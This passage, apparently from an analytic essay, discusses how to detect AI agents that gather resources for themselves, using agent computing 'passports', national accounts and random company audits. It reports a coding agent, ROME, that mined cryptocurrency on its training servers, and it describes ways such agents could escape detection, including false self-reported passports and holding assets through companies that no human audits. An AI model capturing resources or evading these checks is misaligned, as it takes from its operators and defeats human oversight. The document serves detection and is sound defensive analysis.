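Those percentages are assumptions, and real ones would be hard to get. One method Syed and colleagues suggest is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. Suppose a baker alone makes $60 of bread a day, a planning agent alone makes nothing, and together they make $100. The agent adds nothing if it comes first and $40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is $20, and the baker's is the remaining $80. But the bakery would lose $40 a day without the agent. With five contributors, somebody would have to know or guess the output of 32 combinations.

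The passport, which records an individual agent's computing use and output, is more useful than the ledger for detecting agents that capture resources for themselves. If an agent's computing use rises by half and its output stays the same, its employer should ask why. The explanation may be innocent, such as a company reorganizing around a new technology, but the passport would identify the particular agent, which no national total can do. An agent that holds assets through its own company would be harder to detect, because nobody at the company would be reading the passport.

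Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the division of value would be noisy, that companies could relabel or split up work to pay less, that attackers could send false data, and that operators could route transactions through tax havens. A false passport is the most serious of these problems for detecting agents that gather resources for themselves, because the agent it describes may also be the software that fills it in. The computing figure at least has an outside check if it comes from the cloud company's meter.

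### Would an audit find it first?

A skeptic could accept all this and still think that national statistics are the wrong tool. Banks, cloud companies and employers have same-day records of individual payments and jobs. National accounts are published months later, and their errors are far larger than any known capture of resources by AI agents.

The known cases support the skeptic. The team behind ROME, the coding agent that mined cryptocurrency, discovered the mining through a cloud firewall that flagged suspicious traffic from its training servers, not through any statistic. Size matters as well as speed. An extra $17.5 million of computing is too small to notice in the national accounts, but it is almost 9 percent of a $200 million cloud bill, and the finance department will probably ask about it.

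This objection seems right for overbuying and unlawful taking, because in both cases whoever loses money has better records than any statistician. It is weaker for an agent that holds assets through a company, because the company may have no human who would order an audit. The company's bank and cloud provider could still notice the agent, but they have little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time.

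Audits of single firms can also miss small amounts that recur across many firms. No company is likely to investigate an agent that overspends by $10,000 a year, so someone has to combine many companies' records to see that the errors all go in the same direction.

The two approaches could be combined. Statisticians could choose companies at random, and auditors could trace what the agents in each one had bought and run. If 1 percent of companies had an agent using resources for its own ends, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

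$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

If thorough audits of 300 companies found no AI agents gathering resources for themselves, the true share of companies with such agents would probably be below 1 percent. That would be the first real estimate of how common this is. If auditors recognized only half of the cases they came across, they would need to audit about 600 companies for the same confidence. To rule out a share as high as one company in 10,000, even perfect auditors would need to audit about 30,000.

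Random audits would almost certainly miss a single very large hoard. They can also greatly underestimate skilled concealment. Random tax audits in Scandinavia, for example, detected far less evasion among the richest households than leaked bank files revealed. Statisticians would also have to draw the sample from a list that included companies without employees.

The skeptic's argument fails for economy-wide absorption. Auditors could visit every company in the country and find a proper approval for every server without learning that half of the nation's output was going into AI. Only a total would show that. Someone would have to compile it, but they could use data on chip sales and electricity use, which are available sooner than the national accounts.

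The total would be much more informative alongside a figure for the share of spending that people had knowingly approved. Suppose 30 percent of a country's output goes to AI. That is a very large investment, perhaps an unwise one, if people knowingly chose nine-tenths of the spending. But if agents chose nine-tenths of it without anyone checking, nobody would know whether people wanted to spend the money. Auditors could estimate the approved share from the same random sample of companies, by asking the managers who signed the orders what the machines were for.
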